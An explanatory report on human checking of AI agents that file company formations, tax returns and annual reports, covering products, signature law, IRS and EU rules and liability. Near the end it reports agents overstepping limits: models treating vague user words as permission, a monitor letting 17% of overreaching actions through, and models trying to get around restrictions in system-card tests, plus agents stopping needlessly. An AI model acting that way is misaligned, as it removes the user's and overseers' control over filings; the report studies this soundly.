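# Human checking of AI agents that complete regulated filings and transactions for users

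## From answering questions to filing documents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps in other computer systems for a user, such as filling in and submitting a form. Companies now sell agents that handle the regulated paperwork for forming a company, preparing a tax return or filing the yearly report a state requires to keep a company in good standing. People used to do this work themselves over days or weeks, or paid a lawyer, an accountant or a filing service. The sellers promise to cut preparation to minutes. Somebody is still responsible for what is filed, so it matters whether a person checks the document first, how many of the mistakes that person finds, and whether people can check documents as fast as agents prepare them.

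ZenBusiness (2025), a company in Austin, Texas, that sets up and maintains small businesses for their owners, announced the launch of one such product, Velo, on July 22, 2025. In CRM Buyer's *Velo AI Automates Startup Formation and Compliance for Small Businesses*, chief executive Ross Buhrdorf said that, unlike a chatbot, Velo "doesn't just tell you what to do. It can actually execute the task." In his example, an owner types in a few details, and Velo files the formation papers, applies for a tax number, lists the licenses the business needs and tracks later deadlines.

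That description comes from the seller, and the company's other statements support only part of it. ZenBusiness does file documents, and it was forming companies for years before Velo existed. It tells customers that it checks whether a business name is free, prepares and checks the papers, and submits them to the state. Its current product page offers to set up a company and appoint its registered agent (a person or firm that receives legal papers for the business), under the slogan "You approve. Velo does the rest." The June 2026 version of the page also offered to secure a tax number and track license renewals, but the current version no longer includes either offer. Sameer Gulati, the company's president, described Velo's beginnings more modestly in a May 2026 announcement, saying it "started as a copilot that could answer questions."

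The usage figures also suggest that most conversations with Velo are short questions. ZenBusiness (2026) counted 2.5 million conversations in Velo's first year and more than 25,000 hours of talk, or about 36 seconds per conversation, which is too short to form a company. The company also reported that the share of conversations needing a human had fallen from 11.5% to about 3%. Six weeks earlier, SiliconANGLE's *ZenBusiness enhances its AI copilot for new business owners with step-by-step blueprints* (2026) had reported that Velo could handle almost 72% of conversations. Both figures can be right only if they count different things, and neither counts filings. When ZenBusiness launched a more autonomous product, Velo Prime, in August 2026, it left company formation and compliance filings for a later phase. Velo most likely gathers what a filing needs and starts the process, but an outsider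 cannot tell how much of the work from there to the finished filing is done by AI, older software or staff.

In this report, an *agent* carries out steps in other systems, while an *answering tool* only gives information or a draft, which a person must then act on. A *regulated filing* is a document or transaction, such as a tax return, a company's annual report or a prescription renewal, for which the law sets the content, signer or procedure. *Review* is a person's examination of the content against the facts, the source documents and the rules. *Approval* is a person's permission for the agent to submit, which can be given in a second and without any review. As the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, calling software an agent does not make it one under agency law, the body of rules about people who act for other people.

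### One company, step by step

Suppose a baker wants to form a limited liability company (LLC), which generally protects an owner's personal property from the company's creditors. The steps are much the same whichever service she uses, but they take legal effect at different moments.

The baker begins by supplying facts. The startup doola, which lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT form companies through its systems, publishes the sequence its agents follow to collect them: a company name and up to two backups, a registered address, a mailing address, the members (the owners of an LLC), a "responsible party" for tax purposes, and ownership shares that must total exactly 100%. No public record has changed at this point, but the baker may already have given her service the power to sign documents. Under ZenBusiness' *Terms of Use* (2026), a customer who names an authorized signatory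 grants ZenBusiness a limited power of attorney to sign that person's name on formation documents, annual reports and amendments. The power also covers papers dissolving the customer's company, if the owner's inaction forces a dissolution or ZenBusiness finds that her information was false or incomplete. The baker's first act with legal consequences may therefore be accepting the terms of use, before anyone has drafted a document.

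The baker next chooses a business form. Advice on this choice has no legal effect, and neither does the choice itself until it appears in a filing, but a mistake can still go unnoticed. An S corporation is a federal tax status, which an eligible company elects with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), yet ZenBusiness lists "LLC, S-Corp or C-Corp" side by side, as if a state registered all three. A baker who picks the S corporation needs to make a second filing with the IRS, by a separate deadline.

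To form an LLC, the service sends articles of organization, a short founding document, to the state's filing office, usually the secretary of state. The LLC generally comes into existence when that office accepts the articles, or on a later date named in them. After acceptance, a misspelled name is part of the public record, and correcting it normally takes another filing. doola calls its submission step "irreversible" and warns that later edits may bring extra costs or delays. ZenBusiness does not refund filing fees once it has submitted anything to the government.

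The company then needs an employer identification number (EIN), which the IRS uses to identify a business. An agent's submission may not be enough to get one. When doola files the articles, it also emails the responsible party two IRS forms to sign: Form SS-4, the EIN application, and Form 8821, which allows a third party to see the company's tax information. The step takes effect when the IRS assigns the number. ZenBusiness advertises "fully AI-automated EIN procurement" to other platforms that build on its services.

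The list of licenses that Velo produces has no legal effect. A license takes effect when a city, county or state authority grants it. Under ZenBusiness's terms, the customer is responsible for determining whether her business needs one, and the company's state-filing service excludes local, industry-specific, licensing and tax requirements unless her package specifies otherwise. Errors in the list are hard to catch because they can be omissions. If the list leaves out a food permit, the baker opens without one, and no office receives a wrong document that it could reject.

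Annual reports come last and recur for as long as the company exists. In most states, a company must periodically confirm its address, officers and similar facts. The report updates the record when the state accepts it. ZenBusiness warns that missing the deadline can lead to late fees, penalties and the suspension or revocation of the company's status. The service is less automatic than the slogan suggests, because the baker must complete a questionnaire and pay the state's fee at least 15 business days before the due date. ZenBusiness' *How Do I File My Annual Report?* also tells her to place an order first.

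### Five degrees of delegation

Products on the market can be ranked by how much of this work the software does before a person has to act.

1. Answers. LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, put an app inside ChatGPT in March 2026. According to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom announces app in ChatGPT to help users launch businesses*, it answers questions in plain English, explains the differences between business structures and provides checklists for forming an LLC in each state. The user does everything on the checklist.

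2. Drafts. Perplexity's Computer for Taxes produces a completed federal return but does not file it. For PYMNTS's *Can AI Do Your Taxes?*, staff of that trade publication uploaded a wage statement and watched the software work through roughly 20 steps. It arrived at a tax balance $66 lower than a human preparer's version of the same return. When it asked for a Social Security number the testers declined, and it carried on without one. The result was a document in the user's hands, which she could correct, file or throw away.

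3. Fills in the form and stops. TaxGPT sells an agent to accounting firms that opens the firm's own tax software in a browser, enters the figures and runs the software's diagnostics, as Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return* describes. A second AI system then compares the return with the source documents and flags items for the accountant. TaxGPT calls this a review, but in the sense used here it is a software check, since no person has yet examined anything. The accountant must resolve the flagged items and make the final submission. The return is already sitting in the system that will send it, so the remaining distance is short. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* advertises a similar arrangement for simple individual returns, in which a firm's staff check the agents' work and can then file with the IRS from the same platform.

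4. Submits after approval. The doola service works this way, for Wyoming LLCs only. Once the agent has collected the facts and the customer has paid, doola instructs it to show her a complete summary table and to wait for an explicit "submit." The agent then sends the command that files the articles, with a field stating that the user has confirmed. ZenBusiness's promise that "you approve" puts Velo in the same group, at least as the company advertises it.

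5. Submits under standing permission. Standing permission is permission given in advance, within stated limits, for actions that nobody approves one by one. The filing service File.Business, in *Annual reports, filed for you. Zero touch*, offers to file a company's annual reports "silently" by default, two to three weeks before they are due, from the officers and addresses it has on record. A customer can switch on a 48-hour review window. File.Business does not claim that AI does this work, and ordinary software could do it, but the permission has the form that an AI agent would need. The company boasts that 99.6% of its filings are on time, which is no evidence that they are correct. If an owner moves and forgets to update her details, the service will punctually file the old address.

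The later items on this list have fewer documented products. ZenBusiness describes Velo Prime as working while the founder is offline, but the product still requests approval before it acts.

### What changes when software submits

The large step in this series is from preparing a document to submitting it. An answer or a draft has no effect on the outside world until a person acts on it. A submission changes a record, a debt or a right. For example, the state's register now shows a company, the taxpayer has declared what she owes, or the pharmacy may dispense another month of a drug. doola makes the same distinction in its advertising, contrasting "guidance-only integrations" with its own "transactional" one.

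Two cases raise the question of how much this distinction matters. In one, the baker asks a chatbot what to enter in the state's form, pastes in the answer without reading it, and submits the form. In the other, an agent fills in the whole form and shows her a summary, and she types "submit" without reading the summary. The chatbot is an answering tool and the second system is an agent, but in both cases a document that no person has examined is now on the public record.

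The difference matters very little for checking. Both filings were approved without review, so an error in the text would have gone through either way. The fact that a chatbot "only gives advice" is reassuring only if the user reads the advice.

The two cases still differ in what the baker had to do herself. To paste an answer, she had to find the right office, open the right form and match each piece of text to a field. She may also have seen a warning on the state's website or a declaration above the signature box. These steps weren't review, but each gave her a chance to notice something wrong. The agent made all those choices for her, and she approved them with one word. If the agent didn't need even that word, it would have standing permission, and she would have no chance to notice a problem unless somebody had deliberately built one in. Proskauer's lawyers expect that as people get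 used to their tools, they may approve transactions "without vetting them carefully." This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it fits the second case, in which the baker approved everything with one word.

For any product, who performs the act that has legal effect is a separate question from whether anyone examined the content beforehand. The five degrees cover only the first question. A TaxGPT return that an accountant approves with little scrutiny has had less review than a doola filing whose owner read every line of the summary.

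### The "electronic agent" of 1999

American law defined automated agents long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automated tool that independently starts an action or answers an electronic record, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual."

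The drafters had simple machines in mind, such as an online bookseller's website that takes and confirms an order, or a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer when the data fall within preset limits. They treated such a program as a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. So under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically," and left it to the courts to extend the definition if that happened.

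This definition depends on the absence of a person, while the earlier definition of "agent" depends on what the software does, so the two classify products differently. The silent filing at File.Business fits UETA's wording well, with or without AI. TaxGPT's agent is plainly an AI agent, but an accountant submits the return, so the submission falls outside UETA's definition. The doola case is harder and could be argued either way. The customer typed "submit," which is an action by an individual, but the definition covers independent use "in part," and the agent may have assembled the contents of the filing without anyone looking at them.

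The federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, has nearly the same definition, but the wording that Proskauer quotes also specifies that the person must be absent "at the time of the action or response." Under UETA's text, someone might argue that an owner who gave standing permission and checked her details at sign-up had reviewed the later filings. That argument is much weaker under the federal wording, which refers to the moment when the machine acts.

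Whether the software counts as an electronic agent may matter less for the baker than it seems. If it does, its acts bind her as its user, and if her click means that it doesn't, the click is her own act. In their comments, the drafters treat clicking "I agree" as an electronic signature if the person had a chance to read the conditions first, even if they didn't read them. Their example is a website's terms of use, so it applies to a government form only by analogy.

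The analogy is limited because Section 14 covers contracts, and an annual report or a tax return is not a contract. UETA's definition of "transaction" includes governmental affairs, but the drafters dealt with government filings in separate sections and left other law in place, including the law on what it means to sign. The act therefore shows that an unsupervised machine can bind its user to a contract, but whether a state or the IRS must accept a filing that no person has read depends on the rules for that filing, above all on who must sign it.

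## Who signs and who is responsible

A taxpayer who signs Form 1040, the US individual income tax return, declares under penalties of perjury that she has examined the return and its attachments and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, they are "true, correct, and complete." An AI agent can help make the return accurate, for instance by copying figures without slips, but its work doesn't make it true that she examined the return. If she signs without looking, she has made a false statement about what she did, even if every number is right.

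Prosecutors have little reason to pursue someone who signs a correct return without reading it. The tax code makes it a crime to willfully sign a return that one does not believe is true in every material respect, but a careless signer usually believes the return is true. The declaration matters more for establishing that the return is the taxpayer's own, which makes it hard to argue later that the figures were the software's.

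Filing electronically changes how a taxpayer signs but not what she declares. If an accounting firm files for her, she signs Form 8879, the e-file signature authorization. The form shows the return's main totals, such as total tax and the refund or balance due, and repeats the declaration that she has examined a copy of the return. It also lets the firm enter a five-digit PIN as her signature. The firm must have the signed form before it transmits the return. The rules already let someone other than the taxpayer type and transmit the return, so an agent could do both, but she must make the declaration herself.

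A taxpayer who files without a firm chooses her own PIN and proves her identity with a figure from last year's return. An agent that has last year's return could supply both numbers, and the IRS would receive a return that looks properly signed. The obstacle is therefore legal, not technical, and it also applies to people. Under Treasury regulations, someone else may sign an individual's return only in limited circumstances, such as illness or a long absence from the country, and only with a power of attorney. Even then, the taxpayer remains responsible for the return.

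The rules for signing company filings are looser. In Delaware, signing a certificate of formation counts as an oath, under penalties of perjury, that the facts in it are true to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. But the signer need not own the company, and Delaware lets a person sign through an agent or attorney-in-fact. Arrangements like ZenBusiness's power of attorney depend on rules like these. As a result, the person who swears to the baker's address may be a filing service employee who has never met her and knows only what she typed.

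Software cannot itself be the signer under UETA, the model state law on electronic transactions, which defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a *person* adopts with the intent to sign. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws defined "person" to include individuals, companies, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities, and a computer program is none of these. The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code, defines an electronic signature the same way. If someone must verify or swear to a document, the act accepts an electronic signature if it is that of "the person authorized to perform those acts" (U.S. Code, 2004). An agent can put a user's signature on a document, but a person in this legal sense must have adopted it.

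### Whose act it is, and when she can undo it

Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, whether or not anyone reviewed them.

E-SIGN is more cautious. It prohibits denying legal effect to a contract or record solely because an electronic agent helped create or deliver it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The act does not explain when an action meets that condition. State law determines this, and UETA leaves part of the question to other law.

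Treating software as a tool can be harsher on users than the law on human agents. If the baker tells a clerk to record her ownership share as 60% and he writes 40%, she may be able to argue that he lacked authority, because agency law looks at the powers she gave him or appeared to give him. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if software writes 40%, the natural reading of UETA is that she wrote 40%. Courts may soften this for programs that act autonomously, as the drafters allowed.

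Section 10 of UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of an error she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly notify the other side that she did not intend to be bound, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and have gained no benefit from it. The other side cannot remove this right by contract.

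A customer who overlooks a wrong address in the summary that doola shows before submission probably loses this protection, because the summary very likely counts as an opportunity to correct the error. A confirmation screen therefore helps careful users catch errors, but it shifts the loss onto anyone who carelessly misses one. Section 10 also covers only errors made by the individual, so if the baker uses her own agent and it makes the mistake, she has to fall back on the ordinary law of mistake.

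Neither act lets her take back a government filing. Section 10 deals with the effect of a record between parties to a transaction. Notifying her filing service does not change the public register, so she would normally have to file an amendment. E-SIGN also leaves legal duties unchanged, except requirements that a record be on paper or carry a handwritten signature.

### What a tax professional owes: Alert 2026-19

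The baker might hire an accountant who uses an agent. On June 24, 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which disciplines people who represent taxpayers before the agency, issued guidelines for that situation as Alert 2026-19. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints the full text. OPR explained how existing sections of Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for practice before the IRS, apply to generative AI, without creating new duties.

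The central duty is due diligence, under section 10.22. Practitioners must "thoroughly review all AI-created documents" before sending them to a client or the IRS, and verify the facts, citations and calculations. OPR was writing mainly about drafts and does not discuss agents that submit filings. But because the review must come before sending, a practitioner who gave an agent standing permission to file returns, so that some went out unread, could hardly meet this duty.

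Under another rule in Section 10.22, which the alert does not quote, a practitioner who relies on another person's work is presumed to have exercised due diligence if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An accounting partner can therefore rely on a junior's work without redoing all of it. The rule refers to a "person," so it does not clearly cover an AI agent. If it does not, a partner may have to check a return prepared by software more fully than the same return prepared by a second-year associate, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. OPR could have a good reason for this difference, since a firm can question an associate about what he did, but the alert does not compare the two.

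For written tax advice, section 10.37 requires reasonable factual and legal assumptions. OPR says the practitioner must check the citations, read the cases, and confirm forecasts, inputs and formulas. It also says that relying on a system may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of language models, because nobody can fully trace how one reaches an answer. OPR probably means something milder, since it also tells practitioners to treat AI-written advice as a starting point and verify the facts and law independently. A practitioner who has done that does not need to know how the model reached its answer.

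The competence requirement in section 10.35 extends to AI, so practitioners must understand how it develops content and where it fails, and be able to judge whether its output is fit for use. Section 10.36 requires whoever runs the firm's tax practice to take reasonable steps to put procedures in place. OPR takes this to mean training staff, monitoring accuracy, vetting outside tools and documenting all of it. Discipline requires willfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, together with a pattern or practice of violations, so one bad return would not be enough.

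The alert also covers fees. Under section 10.27, billing for hours that nobody worked may be an unconscionable fee, and OPR wants firms to pass AI savings on to clients. If preparation takes minutes and the client gets the benefit, review is most of the labor that a firm can still bill by the hour. Firms that bill hourly therefore have an incentive to review, while firms that charge a flat fee per return lose profit with every minute of it.

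Sections 6713 and 7216 of the tax code impose civil and criminal penalties for unauthorized use or disclosure of return information. OPR tells practitioners to put client data only into secure, enterprise-approved systems.

### Whom these duties reach

Circular 230 binds only some tax professionals. *Drawing the Line*, a February 2026 alert from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, lists attorneys, certified public accountants, enrolled agents, enrolled retirement plan agents and enrolled actuaries. Some other preparers consent to its duties by joining a voluntary IRS program. But preparing returns, even for pay, does not by itself count as "practice" before the IRS. The alert cites *Loving v. IRS*, a 2014 case in which a federal appeals court held that preparers do not represent taxpayers because they cannot bind them. The judges wrote that "tax-return preparers are not agents,"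 using "agents" in the legal sense and referring to human preparers.

So even for the same agent and the same return, the duty to check depends on who is using the agent. A certified public accountant must review the return thoroughly or risk censure, suspension, disbarment from practice or a monetary penalty. A storefront preparer with no credential is not subject to Circular 230, but he faces the tax code's penalties for preparers. He also needs a preparer tax identification number, which the IRS (2025) requires of anyone paid to help prepare a federal return. If the baker uses the agent herself, she has only the declaration above her signature, which is less specific than the duties of the other two, although she is the least expert of the three.

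Circular 230 also does not cover the company that sells the agent, although it binds any practitioners the company employs. The Treasury's regulations under section 7216 do cover firms that develop software for preparing or filing returns, so a vendor can commit a crime by misusing the baker's data. The vendor has no duty comparable to the accountant's for a wrong figure. It might count as a paid preparer if its software makes the substantive tax decisions. The tax code has several exceptions, including one for typing, reproducing or other mechanical assistance, but deciding whether an oven is a deductible expense is more than mechanical assistance.

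Four days after the alert, the IRS merged OPR with the office that registers preparers to form a Tax Professional Management Office (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Sets Up New Tax Professional Management Office*). One office now deals with both groups, but an internal reorganization cannot overturn *Loving*, so bringing every paid preparer under Circular 230 would still take an act of Congress or a different ruling.

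### Britain and the European Union

When assigning responsibility, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks first to the organization that uses the agent. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, states that these systems are not legal entities and should not be treated as such, even if organizations try to blame them for errors. Air Canada lost a case before a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 after suggesting that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

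On October 8, 2026, the ICO repeated the point after reports that agents had bypassed safeguards. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said, "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO made enquiries of several developers and opened a six-week call for evidence. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the consultant Heaton (2026) reads the ICO's position as placing responsibility on the business that uses the tool, and for the most part not on the company that built it.

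The ICO's authority here is over personal data. If an agent puts a director's old home address on a form, the requirement that personal data be accurate may apply, but if it claims the wrong tax relief for a company, the mistake is a matter for the tax authority. The ICO does not specify how much human checking would be enough. It doubts whether organizations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests that they may need to rely on "supervisor agents." ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated November 13, describes the ICO's detailed guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming."

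Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

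Most filing agents are probably not high-risk, though, so Article 14 would not apply to them. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities about benefits. It does not list forming a company or preparing a taxpayer's own return. The benefits entry concerns the authority that assesses a claim, so it would not cover an agent that fills in the application for the claimant. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. Among regulated filings, the most likely exception is medical, because software that helps decide whether a patient should stay on a drug may count as a medical device and can become high-risk that way.

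The Act of 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the duties on Annex III uses. Under the Omnibus reforms, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, those duties now start by December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by August 2, 2028. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that neither the Act nor the reforms expressly address agentic AI. Article 14 will give a European filing service little help in deciding how closely to check its agent, even once the duties apply.

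### When a signer does not check

Court cases show most clearly what can happen to a signer who trusts a machine. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its claims and legal arguments rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and got decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers, without having read the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge did not object to the use of AI itself, and gave weight to their having stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. LoDuca's position is the relevant one for filings because he had trusted an experienced colleague, much as a taxpayer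 trusts a preparer, and his signature still made him responsible for the contents.

Such cases are now common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025, so the current total is at least that high. The database counts decisions rather than penalties, and many of the people involved had no lawyer. OPR's Alert 2026-19 lists the sanctions courts have imposed on lawyers: fines that often run to several thousand dollars, public censure, compulsory ethics courses, default judgments, removal from the case and referral to the state bar.

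These numbers are a weak basis for tax preparers to feel either reassured or alarmed. A false citation is unusually easy to catch, because an opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up and the search takes a minute. The baker's annual report has no opposing party looking for mistakes. The difference between the many court cases and the few known cases about filings may be due more to how often somebody checks afterward than to how often signers fail to check beforehand.

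### Who bears the loss

Suppose the baker's agent overlooks a payment statement and leaves $10,000 of income off her return. At a tax rate of 22%, ignoring other taxes on the income, she has underpaid by $2,200. She would have owed that money anyway, but the error adds interest and possibly a penalty. If the IRS attributes the underpayment to negligence, the penalty is 20% of it, or $440.

A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a professional can qualify if the adviser was competent and had all the necessary information, and the taxpayer followed the advice. Relying on software has worked less well. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected a taxpayer's defense that he had relied on tax software, observing that such software is only as good as the information entered into it. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner*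 (2011), the same court excused a man who had made a single data-entry mistake in his tax program and had otherwise taken care. In both cases, the court assumed that the taxpayer had typed the figures. If an agent reads the documents itself, the taxpayer may have typed nothing, and a court would have to decide whether reasonable care includes checking what the agent read. *Olsen* suggests that it does, because the taxpayer avoided the penalty through his own care.

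Disclosure can help with a doubtful tax position, as opposed to a missing figure. Under a 2026 IRS procedure that the National Law Review summarizes, information on the return itself can count as adequate disclosure and reduce the understatement on which the IRS calculates a penalty. But the amounts must be verifiable, so that on audit the taxpayer "can prove the origin of the amount." A figure that an agent produced without recording its source would fail this test.

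If a professional prepared the return, the professional may bear part of the loss. The client can sue for malpractice, and the IRS can penalize a preparer for taking an unreasonable position. Sometimes the professional refunds part of the fee, as Deloitte Australia did with its $290,000 fee for a government report that contained AI-invented material, according to CFO Brew's *IRS to tax pros*. Clients are paying partly for someone who has insurance, and who has a license and a reputation to lose.

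A vendor's share of the loss depends mostly on its contract. Software terms commonly cap damages at or near the price of the product. Accuracy guarantees shift some of the loss back to the vendor, but they cover less than their name suggests. Intuit, the maker of the tax program TurboTax, has long promised to pay the penalty and interest if a calculation error by the program causes them. That guarantee would not cover the $440 penalty and interest on the baker's return, because the program added correctly and the mistake was the missing income. Intuit's guarantee for returns prepared by its human experts is broader, because it covers an expert's mistakes.

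Neither of these two promises clearly fits agents. If a customer types a wrong number, the vendor can reasonably call it her mistake. If the vendor's agent reads a document and enters a wrong number, it has done what a human preparer does, but a contract can still treat the entry as the customer's if she clicked to approve it. A buyer therefore learns more from a guarantee's wording than from its headline percentage. The guarantee should state who is responsible for an extraction error and whether the customer's approval changes that.

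There is a fair argument for leaving the loss with users, since they know their own facts and a vendor that paid for every error would be insuring customers who never check. But users are often badly placed to find mistakes. In its January report, the ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, particularly one working at speeds or complexities that are hard to follow, and concludes that suppliers must make sure their systems suit their customers. The argument for putting more of the loss on vendors is strongest for errors that users could not see on the approval screen, because their approval then gave the vendor legal protection without giving them a real chance to object.

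### Do the rules say how much to check?

Some legal rules do specify how much must be checked. OPR expects practitioners to review all AI-created documents, not just a sample. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court said that the lawyer responsible for a court paper must personally read and verify every citation in it.

A few rules prescribe a procedure. A paid preparer who claims the earned income credit for a client must complete a checklist on Form 8867, ask follow-up questions when answers seem wrong, and keep records for three years. The credit is a benefit for lower-paid workers, and claims for it have a long history of errors. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

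Almost none of these rules specify how deep a review must go. An accountant told to review a return "thoroughly" still does not know whether to trace every figure to its source or only the large ones. None of the rules specify what share of wrong returns a review should catch, or how many wrong ones may remain afterward. An accountant who spent two minutes on each return and one who spent forty could both truthfully say that they had reviewed every return.

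There are good reasons to leave the standard open. A return with one wage statement needs less attention than one with a bakery, a rental flat and a foreign account, so no fixed number of minutes would suit both. The technology is also changing quickly, which is why OPR declined to give a settled definition of AI. A detailed rule written for last year's mistakes might direct attention away from this year's. People also learn to tick the boxes on a checklist without doing the checks.

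An open standard such as "reasonable" review gets its content from custom and cases, and both may be poor guides here. Leon (2026), in the opinion article *The AI conversation the profession isn't having*, accepts that the duties in the IRS guidance are real but objects that the frameworks for meeting them date from a different generation. The objection has some merit. When an accountant typed each figure herself, she examined the documents while preparing the return, and the later review was a second look. When an agent prepares the return, the review may be the first time any person examines the documents, so a review that used to be reasonable could now be too thin.

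Cases will not correct this quickly, because courts and regulators usually examine a standard of care only after someone has found an error. Circular 230 forbids practitioners to consider the chance of an audit when giving written advice. But the IRS audits only a small share of individual returns, so a firm that cuts its review time may see no consequences for years, while its competitors feel pressure to match its prices. An open standard works best where mistakes come to light, as they do in court, and mistakes in tax returns and annual reports are less likely to be found.

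A compromise would be to let the signer decide how much to review but require her to record it. OPR's best practices already include documenting the use of AI and the steps taken to verify its output. If firms noted which figures a person had traced to a source, and how long that took, a regulator could compare those notes with the errors that surfaced later and use the evidence to define "thoroughly". For the baker filing on her own, the equivalent would be an approval screen that shows where each figure came from, so that she can examine the return with reasonable effort before declaring that she has done so.

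## Asking for approval before submission

A person can check the sources of the figures in a filing only if the agent stops and shows them to her. Products differ in what makes the agent stop, what the person can see and change, and whether the submitted document is the one she approved.

Even a single seller can be unclear about when its agent asks for approval. File.Business, the service with the silent annual reports, also offers an AI assistant called BosAI. The company says BosAI drafts a filing, shows the customer the fees, asks for her approval, submits the filing to the state and stores the stamped confirmation. But the same page advertises a "hands-off" year in which BosAI files contractors' tax forms and pays Delaware's franchise tax on its own. In one testimonial, an online seller who had crossed a Texas registration threshold learned of the problem and its solution "in the same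 message." A buyer can't tell from these marketing claims which filings BosAI will submit only after she approves them.

The simplest rule is that the agent pauses for approval before it submits anything. Other rules depend on the case, such as pausing when a fee is above $100 or a field differs from last year's. A pause before submission suits filings because one recognizable step changes the public record. But it comes too late to prevent some other mistakes, such as emailing the baker's tax details to the wrong person while gathering information.

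When an agent pauses for approval, it may show the person only the values or also where they came from. *IRS AI oversight is now official* (Stratton, 2026) describes a feature of Intuit's software for accountants that shows each source document beside the place where its data appears on the return. Stratton, who works for Intuit, promises that "nothing files itself." Sources are less necessary in the summary table that doola's agent shows, because the customer has just supplied the facts in the same conversation.

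The baker should also be able to correct a value and then see the revised document. If she raises her ownership share from 50% to 60%, someone else's share has to fall, and she hasn't approved that change until she has seen it.

An agent may submit something different from what the user approved, and this is easy to overlook. For example, if a state's website times out after the user clicks "approve," the agent may fill in the form again, with different results. It is safer to freeze the approved document and let the software submit only that version.

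### Who makes the agent stop

Software can enforce a pause by blocking the agent from submitting until a person acts. TaxGPT leaves submission to the accountant, but Accounting Today explains that its agent already operates the software that sends the return. The limit is therefore enforced only if something prevents the agent from pressing the submit button itself.

A seller can instead rely on the model to pause for approval, as doola does. The agent itself reports that the customer has confirmed, so if it misunderstands her, it could report an approval she never gave, unless doola verifies the confirmation another way.

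Models do sometimes mistake a user's words for permission. Anthropic has built an "auto mode" for its programming agent, Claude Code, in which a second model decides whether to block an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The second model let 17% of them through, or about nine. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had recognized the danger but had taken something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed code change, does not authorize overwriting the project's shared history. Similarly, if the baker said "get the company sorted before May," an agent could take that as permission to file.

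A model can also stop too often. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. If an agent stops at 11 p.m. on the due date to ask about a middle initial, the baker could miss the deadline and owe a late fee.

A fixed software rule that pauses an agent for approval can't tell a routine action from a dangerous one of the same kind, so it interrupts for both, and people turn it off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed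 altogether.

An agent may also try to get around a barrier. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. Still, an agent blocked from the state's website might email the form to the filing office instead, so the block has to cover every way the agent could submit a filing.

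For regulated filings, it is probably better to have software enforce a pause for the user's approval before submission, and to let the model decide when to ask questions earlier. Submissions are rare and easy for software to recognize, so a rule that interrupts a programmer 100 times a day would interrupt the baker once or twice a year.

### Tests of whether agents ask

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether models asked for confirmation while operating a computer. The model Sol scored 0.98 out of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for a general category. If these are pass rates, Sol failed about one financial case in 50 and one general case in 14. Seven models from GPT-5.2 onward scored between 0.91 and 0.94 in the general category, so newer models had not clearly improved.

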